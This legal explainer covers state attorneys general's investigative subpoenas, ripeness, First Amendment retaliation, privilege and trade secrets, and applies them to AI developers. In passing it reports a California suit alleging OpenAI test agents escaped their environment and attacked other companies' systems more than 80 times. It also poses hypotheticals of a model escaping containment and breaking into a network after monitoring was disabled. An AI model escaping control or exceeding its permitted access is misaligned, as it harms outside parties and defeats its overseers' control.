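The Court held that the lawyers had no claim to an injunction because they could protect the papers later, at no risk and without a separate suit. The agency could not force the firm to produce anything without going to a judge, and the firm could raise any objection at that hearing. The couple and their lawyers could ask to take part. Federal law made it a crime to ignore a summons, but the Court interpreted the law as exempting anyone who appeared and objected in good faith.

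*Reisman* concerned when a judge should grant an injunction, and the Court did not say that the lawyers lacked standing. Lower courts nonetheless based a broader rule on the case, under which a target can contest a non-self-executing demand only when the government tries to enforce it. They eventually applied the rule to state attorneys general as well as federal agencies. The rule makes sense if the only harm from a subpoena is that the target must surrender its records. It works less well if the demand itself makes people stop speaking, publishing or giving money, because a hearing a year later cannot undo that harm.

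The rule never applied to demands that carry a direct penalty for refusal, so Spirit AeroSystems could challenge Texas's "request to examine" in federal court immediately.

### Google's suit against Mississippi

Jim Hood, Mississippi's attorney general, spent more than a year publicly accusing Google of profiting from leading people to illegal drugs and pirated films. He threatened legal action, and in October 2014 he served Google with a 79-page subpoena under the state's consumer protection law. It covered the company's search engine, advertising and YouTube.

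Google sued that December. It argued that Hood was punishing it for choices about what to show users, that the First Amendment protected those choices, and that federal law shielded it from liability for what other people posted. It claimed to be harmed by the pressure to change those choices, the burden of the subpoena, and the threat of prosecution. In March 2015 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, barred Hood from enforcing the subpoena and from suing or prosecuting Google over content other people created.

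The Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction in *Google, Inc. v. Hood* (2016). Hood had not asked a state court to enforce the subpoena, and until he did, Google faced no penalty for refusing to comply. The judges saw no reason to review a state's non-self-executing subpoena earlier than they would a federal agency's. They thought respect for state courts should, if anything, make federal judges more reluctant to step in, because Google could make the same arguments in Mississippi state court.

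The court also found the threatened lawsuits and prosecutions too vague and too distant to block. It expressed no opinion on whether the subpoena was reasonable or whether Google could be liable for anything. Google's challenge to the subpoena would probably have failed even with better evidence of pressure, because the ruling depended heavily on the type of subpoena.

### Twitter's suit against Texas

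On January 8, 2021, two days after a crowd attacked the U.S. Capitol, Twitter permanently banned President Trump. Five days later Ken Paxton, Texas's attorney general, announced civil investigative demands (CIDs) to Twitter, Google, Facebook, Apple and Amazon Web Services. According to Law Street Media's *9th Circuit Issues Amended Opinion in Twitter-Texas AG Dispute*, he objected to "the seemingly coordinated de-platforming of the President". He asked Twitter for documents on how it decided which posts and users to remove.

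Twitter sued Paxton in federal court in San Francisco that March, claiming he was retaliating for the ban. It said the investigation interfered with its freedom to make such decisions and forced it to spend time and money. Judge Maxine Chesney dismissed the case as unripe, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed in March 2022 and again that December, with different reasoning.

The first opinion in *Twitter v. Paxton*, Nelson (2022), relied on prudential ripeness, a doctrine that lets judges postpone a dispute that isn't ready for decision, even if the Constitution would permit them to hear it. Texas was investigating whether Twitter had misled users about how it moderated posts. The judges also commented on the merits, suggesting that Twitter's public promises of fairness might be misleading commercial speech, which the First Amendment does not protect. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press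 asked the court to reconsider, because a publisher that calls itself fair could face the same accusation. The amended opinion omitted that suggestion.

The amended opinion also changed the ground of the dismissal. Judge Ryan Nelson (2022), in *Twitter, Inc. v. Ken Paxton*, now held that the case was constitutionally unripe, because Twitter had not alleged an injury that a federal court could remedy. He gave two main reasons:

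- Twitter said that the investigation had chilled its speech but did not identify any decision that it had made differently. A general statement of that kind was a legal conclusion and not a fact.
- The CID was non-self-executing, and Twitter had faced no penalty for refusing to comply. The company could not create an injury by choosing to spend money on a demand that it was free to ignore.

The first reason concerns what Twitter left out of its complaint, so a company with better evidence could avoid it, but the second would apply to almost any state subpoena. Twitter may have had trouble with the first because it kept Trump off the platform until November 2022, more than a year and a half after it sued Paxton. A company that publicly stands by its decision has difficulty showing that an investigation frightened it.

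### How Media Matters won an injunction

In November 2023 the watchdog group Media Matters reported that X, formerly Twitter, had shown big companies' ads next to antisemitic and other hateful posts. It also reported that Elon Musk, X's owner, had endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. On November 20, X sued the group and Eric Hananoki, the reporter who wrote the article. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation of Media Matters under the state's consumer protection law the same day.

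According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), Paxton called Media Matters a "radical anti-free speech organization" and encouraged other attorneys general to look into it in a press release and an interview. His civil investigative demand sought, among other records, the group's communications about X and information about who paid for its research on X.

Media Matters and Hananoki sued Paxton in Washington, D.C., where the group is based. Paxton argued that the court had no jurisdiction over him, but the judges disagreed because he had arranged to have the civil investigative demand served there. Media Matters therefore had a stronger argument for jurisdiction than Exxon had in Texas. An attorney general could avoid giving a company that argument by serving the company's registered agent in the attorney general's own state.

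In April 2024 Judge Amit Mehta barred Paxton from enforcing the CID or continuing the investigation. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court for the capital, upheld the injunction on May 30, 2025. The court treated the retaliatory investigation itself as an injury Media Matters had already suffered, so Media Matters could sue even though Paxton had not asked a court to enforce the CID.

A plaintiff has a retaliation claim if it can show that:

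- the First Amendment protected what it said or did
- the official responded with an action serious enough to deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again
- the official took that action because of the protected speech

The article about X was plainly protected. To show that the investigation would deter an ordinary publisher, the group offered sworn evidence that Hananoki had cut back his reporting on subjects connected with the investigation and that editors had become more cautious about stories on Musk and X. The most important factual difference between the two cases is that Twitter offered no comparable evidence.

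Paxton's words helped to show the connection between the article and the investigation. He had announced the investigation within days of the article and attacked Media Matters' politics and its attitude to free speech. He submitted no sworn statement giving another reason for investigating. In Exxon's case, Judge Caproni had read Healey's accusation of deception as a sign that she sincerely suspected fraud. Paxton also suggested that the public might have been deceived, but he criticized Media Matters' views at the same time, which made an innocent explanation harder to accept.

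Media Matters has used the same theory against a federal agency. In 2025 the FTC sent it a CID, which the group claimed was retaliation for its reporting, including the article about X. A federal judge blocked that demand too, according to an order from the D.C. Circuit (2025).

The group has two advantages that most companies lack. Its whole business is publishing criticism, so an interruption is easy to recognize as a loss of speech. It is also small enough for a judge to believe that a state investigation would frighten it. A company with billions of dollars in revenue and a large legal department would find it harder to persuade a judge that a subpoena had silenced it, though the legal test is how an ordinary speaker would react, not an unusually brave one.

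### First Choice and the demand for donors' names

The events behind First Choice's case began in 2022, when Matthew Platkin, then New Jersey's attorney general, set up a Reproductive Rights Strike Force. The strike force published a consumer alert accusing pregnancy centers of giving women false or misleading information about abortion. It invited people who believed they had been deceived to complain, but nobody complained about First Choice.

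The state demanded the names, telephone numbers, addresses and employers of everyone who had donated other than through one particular webpage. This covered about 5,000 donations, including those made at benefit dinners and in church collections, according to First Choice Women's Resource Centers' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiff's Renewed Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The state argued that some donors might have been misled because two of the group's three websites did not make clear that it opposed abortion. First Choice replied that both sites carried disclaimers saying it did not provide or refer for abortions, and that one of them had no way to donate.

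Federal judge Michael Shipp twice held that First Choice had sued too early. Meanwhile, a New Jersey judge granted the state's motion to enforce the subpoena but expressly declined to decide the constitutional objections, according to the question presented in the U.S. Supreme Court's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Platkin* (2025). First Choice produced more than 2,300 pages but no donors' names. When Attorney General Platkin asked for sanctions, the state judge refused, holding that the group had responded fully.

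A divided panel of the Third Circuit agreed with Shipp, and First Choice took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court.

The attorneys general of 20 other states and the District of Columbia filed a brief there supporting New Jersey. According to Sidley's *Supreme Court's First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options*, they argued that these demands are routine, that early federal suits would disrupt the usual negotiations, that confidentiality rules protect donors, and that state judges can decide constitutional objections.

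Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for a unanimous Court, rejected those arguments as reasons to keep First Choice out of federal court. He started from *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which the Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the names of a civil rights group's members. People are less willing to join or support a group if the government may learn their names. Gorsuch reasoned that a demand for those names therefore burdens a group's rights from the moment the state makes it until the demand goes away.

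The Court had evidence of this effect from several donors, who had sworn that they would have been less likely to give if they had known the state might learn who they were. The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *United States Supreme Court Decision* reports that the justices also relied on "common sense" about how people react to such demands. They compared the subpoena to the sword of Damocles, which frightens the person beneath it even if it never falls.

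This reasoning also answered the argument that the subpoena was non-self-executing, meaning that the state needed a court order to enforce it. The subpoena commanded First Choice to comply and warned of contempt, and the need for a judge's approval would not reassure donors. Nor would a promise to keep their names confidential, because they feared disclosure to the state itself. Gorsuch asked whether it would have helped the NAACP if Alabama had promised to keep its membership lists private.

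New Jersey had also tried to narrow its demand the day before the Third Circuit argument. It told First Choice that, for the time being, it wanted only the names of people who had donated through links on the client websites, but it reserved the right to ask for others later. The justices held that First Choice still had an injury because the state was still demanding some donors' names. An attorney general who wants to avoid a federal suit would do better to drop such a demand completely.

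The Court refused to make First Choice litigate in state court first. Congress wrote section 1983 to let people bring claims against state officials in federal court. If a group had to start in state court and lost, preclusion might then bar it from federal court, which the Court called a "preclusion trap".

First Choice also said that it would have to search about 20 terabytes of data, and that the work would take its leaders more than a month. The finding of injury did not depend on these burdens. Expense is companies' most common complaint about subpoenas, but *First Choice* gives them no new way to raise it in federal court.

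### What the Court left undecided

In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court was "not asked to decide the merits", according to the opinion as quoted by Americans United for Life (2026), an anti-abortion legal group. The Court sent the case back to the Third Circuit, which returned it to Shipp.

The day after the Supreme Court's ruling, Jennifer Davenport, who had succeeded Platkin as New Jersey's attorney general, asked a state judge in Essex County to resume the state case and decide whether the subpoena was enforceable, according to Bloomberg Law's *NJ Seeks to Advance Pregnancy Center Probe Despite SCOTUS Ruling* (2026). If the state judge ruled before the federal judge did, preclusion could again become a problem for First Choice. A right to sue in federal court is less useful if the state can first obtain a final judgment in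 state court.

On June 15, 2026, with the legality of the subpoena still undecided, First Choice amended its complaint and asked Shipp for a preliminary injunction. The motion was listed for July 20. The group's three claims differ in how much of the subpoena they could defeat.

First Choice Women's Resource Centers challenges the whole subpoena as retaliation. Under the test it asked Shipp to apply, the group must show that hostility to its speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision to issue the subpoena. Davenport would then have to show that her office would have issued it anyway. As evidence, the group cited Platkin's warnings to "beware of Crisis Pregnancy Centers", his description of abortion opponents as extremists, the absence of complaints and the breadth of the demand. It also argued that the state had not investigated Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions,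 even though some of Planned Parenthood's donation pages also did not mention that organization's mission.

Some of this evidence is ambiguous. Platkin accused pregnancy centers of misleading women, which under Caproni's reasoning in Exxon's case could show that he genuinely suspected deception. The comparison with Planned Parenthood depends on whether the two organizations' conduct was similar. The lack of complaints helps First Choice more, because Platkin had publicly asked for them and received none.

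The second claim, based on freedom of association, concerns the names of donors and medical staff and the group's dealings with its partners. The state must satisfy exacting scrutiny, which requires a sufficiently important interest, a substantial connection between that interest and the information, and a demand narrowly tailored to the interest. California's rule that charities report their major donors failed that test in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), even though the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that preventing fraud was important. New Jersey has a more specific purpose than California did, since it is investigating one group, but it must explain why it needs donors' names to judge statements on a website. New York's courts compromised in *Evergreen* by narrowing a subpoena and letting the investigation continue.

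The third claim is that the subpoena interferes with First Choice's religious autonomy, which would not help an ordinary business.

### How much of *Twitter v. Paxton* survives

*Twitter v. Paxton* is still important because the Ninth Circuit covers California, where many technology companies are based. A federal trial judge there must follow it unless a later Supreme Court decision is "clearly irreconcilable" with its reasoning, a standard the Ninth Circuit set in *Miller v. Gammie* (2003).

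Sidley reads *First Choice* narrowly, as depending on the combination of a section 1983 suit and an injury to freedom of association. A target could use the holding to resist a demand for donor lists, members' identities, event attendance records or a trade association's internal strategy. For other constitutional rights, it might help only if the target could show a similarly concrete and immediate harm. On this reading, Twitter would still lose, because Texas asked how the company moderated posts, not who supported a cause.

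King & Spalding reads the decision more broadly, noting that most subpoenas, like New Jersey's, command compliance and mention contempt. It counts editorial judgment, political activity, religious exercise and the privacy of members among the interests that could support a federal suit. If that is right, a social media company could challenge a demand for its moderation records as soon as the demand arrived, provided it affected the company's decisions. Both firms advise companies that receive subpoenas, so they have some reason to draw attention to new ways of resisting them, but neither claims that every subpoena can now be challenged.

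The broad reading fits the Court's reasoning better. The demand harmed First Choice because people could change their behavior in response to it before any judge was involved, and a publisher can do that as easily as a donor. So the Ninth Circuit's second reason, that a non-self-executing CID cannot injure a target that has faced no penalty, is hard to defend in First Amendment cases. The Ninth Circuit had changed the ground of its *Twitter* decision from prudential to constitutional ripeness, so the decision rested on the question that the Supreme Court later answered.

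But the other reason for dismissing Twitter's case, its lack of evidence, holds on either reading. First Choice had sworn statements from donors, and Media Matters had evidence from its reporters and editors. Twitter had only its own claim that the investigation was affecting it. The Supreme Court's willingness to rely on common sense might help a company fill a small gap in its evidence, but *NAACP* and later cases had already established that people fear having their names disclosed. There is no equally settled assumption about how a large company reacts to questions about its policies.

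The Fifth Circuit's preference in *Google v. Hood* for leaving constitutional objections to state courts conflicts with the Supreme Court's refusal to make First Choice go to state court first. Google's claim that the subpoena was an unreasonable search would probably still be premature, because a company that merely objects to producing its records is not harmed until a judge orders it to produce them. The *Reisman* rule still appears to apply to ordinary complaints about relevance, burden and privilege.

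### Could an AI developer claim the same injury?

None of these courts has decided a case about an attorney general's demand for a frontier developer's evaluation plans, test results or incident reports. The comparison with donors' names is weak, because a table of test scores does not identify anyone who supports a cause, and nobody is likely to leave an association because the state has seen it. The developer may strongly object to disclosing trade secrets, but that harm would come from handing over the records, not from receiving the demand, and a judge could prevent it later with a protective order.

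Some testing records might identify outside researchers who tested a model in confidence, employees who reported a danger, or organizations that worked with the developer on a policy campaign. If researchers stated under oath that they would stop helping because the state might learn their names, the developer would have evidence similar to First Choice's. It would still have to show that its relationship with the researchers was a protected association. The First Amendment gives much less protection to commercial relationships, such as one with a contractor who tests software for a fee. The developer would have a better argument if the records concerned a coalition that campaigned on AI legislation, but a demand for those records would be only loosely connected to testing.

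The developer might instead compare itself to a publisher. Model tests often measure whether a system refuses certain requests or expresses political opinions, so test records could reveal the company's decisions about what its product should say. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court treated a social media company's selection and arrangement of other people's posts as expression. It is less settled whether a chatbot's answers are also expression. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech at that early stage of a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies.

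Even if a court accepted the comparison, its strength would depend on the type of test. Deciding how a model discusses an election looks much more like editorial judgment than measuring whether it can break into a computer network does. The developer would also need to show what it had changed because of the subpoena, which Twitter had trouble doing. It might point to a safety paper that its researchers withdrew or a political topic that it told its model to avoid. An allegation that engineers had begun to write less candidly about test failures would be riskier. A judge might accept that as a loss of speech, or might conclude that the employees were afraid of creating evidence against their employer.

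A retaliation claim avoids some of these problems because the protected speech need not appear in the records. For example, a developer that criticized an attorney general's proposed AI law and received a subpoena for its testing records a few days later could argue that the subpoena was punishment for the criticism. The developer would need evidence of motive, such as a statement by the attorney general attacking the company's politics, and some sign that the investigation would deter an ordinary company from speaking. The attorney general could answer that the office would have asked for the records anyway. That answer would be convincing if there had been a serious incident or if the company's published safety claims appeared false, but much less so if the office had no complaint, incident or company statement to investigate.

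The attorney general's location also matters. A California developer that sued an Alabama or Texas official in California would face the same jurisdiction problem as Exxon. If it sued in the official's state instead, a different appeals court's decisions would apply, including *Google v. Hood* in Texas.

A federal judge could also block only part of the subpoena. The judge might block a demand for the names of outside researchers or political allies because it made them less willing to associate with the company, and leave the dispute over test results to the state courts.

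## Privilege, trade secrets and confidentiality

A company that loses its challenge to a subpoena can still withhold privileged material, mainly its lawyers' advice and their preparation for litigation. It normally has to produce its trade secrets, though often under a protective order that still lets the attorney general use them to build a case.

### The Facebook app review

The leading decision on privilege in an attorney general's investigation is *Attorney General vs. Facebook, Inc* (2021), by Justice Kafker of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court. In March 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook hired the law firm Gibson Dunn to find out which other apps had misused its users' data and what liability the company might face. The lawyers designed the review and recruited outside technical experts. The team, which at times had as many as 300 people, screened millions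 of apps, then ran background and technical checks on the suspicious ones.

Maura Healey, the Massachusetts attorney general in the Exxon case, was investigating the same problem. Facebook described its review to her in detail, and in November 2018 she used those descriptions to write a new CID. They disagreed about six of its requests. Five were for lists of apps, such as 6,000 with many users and those Facebook thought posed an elevated risk, and for facts such as who had developed each app. Facebook could answer these in a spreadsheet. The sixth was for all internal communications about many of the apps.

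Facebook refused, and in August 2019 Healey asked a court to compel compliance. She argued that Facebook had lost its right to object because it never asked a judge to set the CID aside. The justices disagreed because Facebook had explained its objections, met with her staff and produced at least 15,000 documents. So in Massachusetts, a company that cooperates may keep a right to object that it would lose if it only sent a letter of refusal and waited.

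Facebook first relied on attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of obtaining legal advice, but not the facts they discuss. Otherwise, a company could keep any fact from investigators by telling it to its lawyer. The justices held that the privilege did not cover the five lists, since Facebook could supply them without revealing any communication with its lawyers.

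The sixth request covered messages about the review among Facebook, its law firm and the review team, which were "almost certainly" privileged. But it also went back to April 2014, four years before the review began, and included messages between employees who were neither lawyers nor acting for lawyers. The justices told Facebook to prepare a detailed privilege log, a list of withheld documents that lets the other side challenge each claim. During the appeal, Facebook had provided one log with 947 entries and another that withheld 40,108 documents by category. An investigator would find it hard to check from the second log whether each document was privileged.

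The U.S. Chamber of Commerce reported that it had led a brief in *Attorney General v. Facebook, Inc.* arguing that all the communications were privileged. The justices shared part of the concern behind that position, repeating an earlier warning that opening internal investigations to outsiders would penalize organizations for seeking legal advice. But they interpret the privilege narrowly because it keeps evidence from investigators and courts.

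Facebook's second argument relied on the work product doctrine, which protects documents prepared because of expected litigation, even if nobody sends them to a lawyer or client. The trial judge had rejected this argument, viewing the review as a continuation of Facebook's routine policing of apps, which had taken action against about 370,000 apps in 2017. The justices disagreed because the review had its own staff and methods, concentrated on past misconduct and began when lawsuits were almost certain. Facebook faced more than 50 lawsuits by the end of 2018. It had not started any such review when it first learned of the Cambridge Analytica problem in 2015. The review also served business purposes, but the doctrine still applied because Facebook would not have compiled the lists without the threat of litigation.

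Work product is easier to obtain than privileged communications. Opinion work product, which reveals a lawyer's impressions or legal theories, is almost always protected. Investigators can get fact work product by showing that they have a substantial need for it and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship. Healey met that standard because only Facebook had the data and expertise to identify the apps, and repeating its review would have taken years. The justices acknowledged that she was "piggy-backing" on the company's work, which the rules normally prohibit.

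A list of the apps that the review team considered risky might show how the lawyers assessed Facebook's liability, though a list of popular apps would reveal little. The justices sent the case back for the trial judge to compare each request with what Facebook had already disclosed. Facebook had defended its conduct by publicizing the review in press releases and in Mark Zuckerberg's statements to Congress, so it could not then stop others from checking what it had said.

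### Reviews of testing incidents

An AI developer might hire outside lawyers to investigate after a model escapes from its test environment. If a court followed the Facebook ruling, the developer could withhold the lawyers' interview notes and their memo on its liability. But it would have to produce relevant test plans, computer logs and engineers' messages created before the review, unless they were privileged for some other reason. The attorney general could also question the engineers about what happened, but not about what they told the lawyers.

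The developer would probably have a weaker work product claim than Facebook had, because it would need to know why its containment failed before testing another model, even if nobody was likely to sue. Merely sending the findings through a law firm would not protect them. Kafker cited a 2017 ruling about a data breach at the insurer Premera Blue Cross, in which a federal judge held that having a consultant report to outside lawyers and labeling its work privileged was not enough. In 2020 another federal judge made Capital One hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway.

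The safest arrangement is to run two reviews. Engineers find and fix the technical problem as part of their normal work, and a separate team working for the lawyers assesses the company's legal position. The attorney general could obtain the engineers' findings but very little of the lawyers' work. If the company published an account of the lawyers' findings, it would weaken its claim to keep the underlying analysis secret.

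An attorney general might still show a substantial need for facts that the lawyers' team compiled, for example if the company has changed the model since the incident, so the test cannot be repeated. That showing would be weaker if the original logs survived and the state's own experts could interpret them.

California and New York also protect reviews by lawyers. California gives absolute protection to writings that reflect a lawyer's opinions or legal theories. The state's Supreme Court held in *Costco Wholesale Corp. v. Superior Court* (2009) that attorney-client privilege covered a lawyer's entire opinion letter, including the factual parts, though the other side could still seek the facts elsewhere. In *Spectrum Systems International Corp. v. Chemical Bank* (1991), New York's highest court protected a law firm's report to a bank about suspected fraud by employees and suppliers.

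A company that shows its lawyers' report to the state to earn goodwill can lose the privilege. In *McKesson HBOC, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2004), a California appeals court held that a company had waived its protection by giving its lawyers' report to federal investigators, even though the investigators had signed confidentiality agreements. Investors who were suing the company could then obtain the report. A company that wants to cooperate is therefore usually better off presenting the facts without the lawyers' analysis.

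### Self-incrimination

Corporations lack the privilege against self-incrimination because it protects human beings from being forced to help convict themselves. A corporation acts only through people, and its records are often the best evidence of what it did, so such a privilege would make most business laws very hard to enforce. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employee who keeps a company's records must produce them even if they incriminate that employee.

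The New Jersey business that "gifted" cannabis argued that this rule did not cover its older records because it was not a corporation before April 2021. Until then it had a single owner, and it claimed that the owner's personal privilege protected those records. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, the courts rejected this argument because the records concerned licenses, advertising and age checks, which were business matters whatever legal form the business took. The appeals court did not think the trial judge needed to look at the documents before ruling.

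Employees keep the privilege against self-incrimination for their own testimony. Suppose an attorney general asks an engineer under oath whether she switched off the monitoring of a model that later broke into another company's network. She can refuse to answer if the answer might help prosecutors convict her of a crime, but not because it would embarrass her or damage her employer. If the state has subpoenaed testimony from the company itself, the company may have to prepare someone else to answer. In a later civil case, a New York court may draw an unfavorable conclusion from her silence, but California's Evidence Code forbids this.

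Any attorney-client privilege over what an engineer tells the company's lawyers belongs to the company. The company can waive it and give her statements to the state without her consent. Lawyers normally warn employees of this before interviewing them.

### Trade secrets

California defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. A developer's unpublished training methods would probably qualify, and so might test questions that would lose their value if made public.

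Section 1060 of California's Evidence Code lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it, unless the refusal would "tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". That exception is broad enough to matter in many consumer protection investigations. The leading case is *Bridgestone/Firestone, Inc. v. Superior Court* (1992), in which people suing over a tire failure wanted the manufacturer's rubber formulas. The Court of Appeal set out three steps:

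- The company must show that the information is a trade secret.
- The other side must explain specifically why it needs the information to prove its case.
- The company must then show why a protective order would not be enough.

The manufacturer won because the plaintiffs' expert had not explained how the formulas would help prove their case. An attorney general who has not yet sued has no formal claims to prove, so it is unclear how strictly a judge would apply the second step to an investigative subpoena. The state would argue that the information need only be reasonably relevant to the investigation.

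New York's courts take a similar approach in lawsuits. Once a company shows that information is a trade secret, the other side must show that the information is indispensable and unavailable elsewhere. In an investigation, a judge can protect the secret by attaching conditions to the subpoena under CPLR 2304.

Judges usually prefer a protective order to letting a company withhold trade secrets, because the order addresses the harm companies fear most, disclosure to competitors. The attorney general does not compete with the company and can investigate without giving the information to anyone who does. In *Baldwin*, a case about runoff from a housing development, the California Court of Appeal cited a 2019 ruling that rejected Uber's confidentiality objections to San Francisco's subpoenas because a protective order was in place.

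The order in *Baldwin* also let the water board show protected records privately to a judge if it needed them to justify its findings. Anyone who agreed to be bound by the order had to accept the San Diego court's authority to enforce it. An order covering an AI developer's code could go further, for example by letting the state's experts examine the code only on the company's premises, on a computer with no internet connection.

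A developer's outright refusal would be most likely to succeed if disclosure would be dangerous and the information would add little to the investigation. A copy of an unreleased model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, might meet both conditions. A thief could use the weights to run the model, and the state could probably learn more by watching the company test it. Test results would be much harder to withhold, because they may be the only direct evidence of what the company knew.

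### Public records requests

Journalists, competitors and advocacy groups can ask a state agency for its files. California's Public Records Act exempts records of the attorney general's investigations, and the state's Supreme Court held in *Williams v. Superior Court* (1993) that the exemption for investigatory files continues after an investigation ends. This exemption allows the attorney general's office to refuse a request but does not by itself require refusal. Section 11183 protects companies more firmly by making it a crime to divulge confidential business information. A company can also sue to stop an agency from releasing records it is legally required to keep confidential.

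New York's Freedom of Information Law gives investigative files less lasting protection. The attorney general's office can withhold law enforcement records only to the extent that release would cause particular harms, such as interference with an investigation or court case. That reason may no longer apply once the investigation closes.

A separate New York exemption covers trade secrets and business information whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position. A company should claim this exemption when it hands over the records, because the office must then notify the company and give it ten business days to justify the claim before releasing anything. Under the state's ethics code, public employees also should not disclose confidential information they learn at work, though this protection is weaker than a criminal penalty.

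### How confidential material becomes public

An attorney general who sues a company can reveal what it told investigators. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reported in November that California Attorney General Rob Bonta had sued OpenAI over AI agents that escaped from its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. His complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, states that OpenAI had recently admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California's confidentiality rule did not prevent this disclosure, because it lets the attorney general's department use evidence in court.

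A company can ask the judge to seal sensitive parts of a complaint or exhibit, but the public has a presumptive right to see court records. In California, a judge can seal a record only to protect an interest that overrides that right, and must seal no more than necessary. In New York, the judge must make a written finding of good cause. Source code might meet these standards, but an embarrassing test result probably would not, especially if the case is about whether the company misled the public about safety. Evidence is even harder to keep secret at trial, where witnesses discuss it in open court. A company that settles before the state files suit can avoid disclosure in court records and at trial, though the settlement itself may be public.

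Attorneys general often investigate large companies together, and one office may pass records to the others, which creates another confidentiality risk. California requires the receiving agency to agree to confidentiality, but New York's section 63(12) does not. Each receiving state also has its own public records law, which may require disclosure even if an investigator has promised confidentiality. The company should therefore ask every office in the group to sign the same confidentiality agreement and to notify it before releasing any records.

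Consumers or investors who sue a company can also obtain these records, often by asking for everything it gave the state. They must still show that the documents are relevant to their case, but the company can no longer argue that collecting them would be a great burden.

### Users' conversations

Some test records contain real people's conversations with a chatbot. For example, engineers may replay old conversations to see how a new model would respond. The federal Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store the public's electronic messages from disclosing the contents, and limits how the government can obtain them.

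Under the Stored Communications Act, a state investigator can use an administrative subpoena to get a customer's name, address, connection times and payment details. The Act's text also allows a subpoena for the contents of some older messages if the government notifies the customer, but in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) a federal appeals court held that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for the contents of emails. An attorney general investigating a civil consumer protection violation usually cannot get a warrant. California's electronic privacy law lets civil investigators use a subpoena only if no other state or federal law prohibits it.

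Courts have not settled whether the Act covers conversations with a chatbot. Congress wrote the Act for services that carry messages between people or store data for customers. A court could consider a chatbot's developer the recipient of the user's message, and the Act lets a recipient consent to disclosure. The Act also protects remotely stored data only if the provider may not access the contents for purposes beyond storage and processing, and many developers reserve the right to train models on users' conversations. In 2024 a California appeals court used similar reasoning to hold that the Act did not protect messages on Snapchat and Meta's services, because the companies could use them for their own business purposes. The state's Supreme Court agreed to review that decision.

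An attorney general can avoid much of this problem by asking for tests in which employees or software acted as the user. Users can also consent to the disclosure of their own conversations. Another option is to remove identifying details. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in 2025 to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with such details removed. That was discovery between private parties, but an attorney general could propose the same method. It would reduce the harm to users, but the Act might still apply because the records would still contain the contents of messages.

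### Redactions and the fear of leaks

Companies often prefer to redact sensitive passages before handing documents over. Redaction is a normal way to protect privileged material in a document that also contains facts, and the Massachusetts justices approved of it in the Facebook case. Redacting a trade secret is harder to justify, since a protective order would let the state read the passage without making it public. SB 53 allows AI developers to redact the safety documents they publish, but that permission doesn't cover documents they give to the attorney general's investigators.

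Attorneys general distrust redactions because the company decides what to hide, and an investigator cannot tell whether a blacked-out line contains a trade secret or evidence of a violation. As the U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Morton Salt*, investigators seek information from people who could provide it but are "most interested in not doing so". In his complaint against OpenAI, Bonta objects to the company's redacted documents for much the same reason. Katherine Robertson, who was leading Alabama's investigation of OpenAI, said there were "so many reasons to not trust" large technology companies, according to Knowles (2026), in *Katherine Robertson*, but she was complaining about incomplete answers and did not mention redactions.

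Companies also have reason to doubt that an attorney general's office will keep their information confidential. During *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, the case about charities' donors, the foundation found that the California attorney general's office had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 confidential donor forms on its website. In 2022 the same office exposed the personal details of about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry concealed guns. California's criminal penalty for divulging business secrets does little to prevent such mistakes. A leaked description of how to get around an AI model's safeguards could also harm people outside the company.

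The company can reduce the risk by letting investigators read the full document at its lawyers' office and giving them a redacted copy to keep, with a list explaining each redaction. If the two sides still disagree about a passage, a judge can read it privately and decide whether the state may have it.

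## Federal laws that can block a state subpoena

Federal law can stop a state investigation in two ways, both called preemption. It can displace the state law that the attorney general wants to enforce, which leaves nothing to investigate, or it can leave that law in force but remove the power to demand records. As of December 2026, Congress had not passed a statute that does either specifically for AI developers, though several proposals would displace some state AI laws. Federal secrecy rules can also keep certain test results from the states.

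A target has difficulty using the first kind of preemption early. In Google's Mississippi case, for example, the Fifth Circuit did not decide whether section 230, the federal law on liability for other people's posts, protected the company. Under *Oklahoma Press*, and under *Anheuser-Busch* in New York, a judge will usually let an investigation continue if the state law arguably applies. An attorney general can also cite several state laws, and the company would then have to show that federal law displaces every one that supports the demand.

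### Inspecting a bank and suing it

The leading case on the second kind of preemption began in 2005, when Eliot Spitzer was New York's attorney general. Howe, whose firm had filed a brief supporting New York, writes in *Opinion Recap* that public data suggested several national banks had made a disproportionate number of high-interest loans to minority borrowers. To find out whether the banks had broken the state's fair-lending laws, Spitzer sent them letters requesting nonpublic information about their lending "in lieu of subpoena."

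The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency, charters and supervises national banks. The OCC and a banking trade group sued to stop Spitzer. A federal judge barred him from demanding records or suing the banks, and the Second Circuit agreed.

The dispute was over the meaning of "visitorial powers" in the National Bank Act of 1864. Under the act, nobody may exercise these powers over a national bank except as federal law authorizes or as "vested in the courts of justice". Visitation is an old term for a government's right to supervise the corporations it creates. A visitor could inspect a corporation's books at any time without giving a reason. The OCC had issued a regulation that treated state enforcement suits as visitation too.

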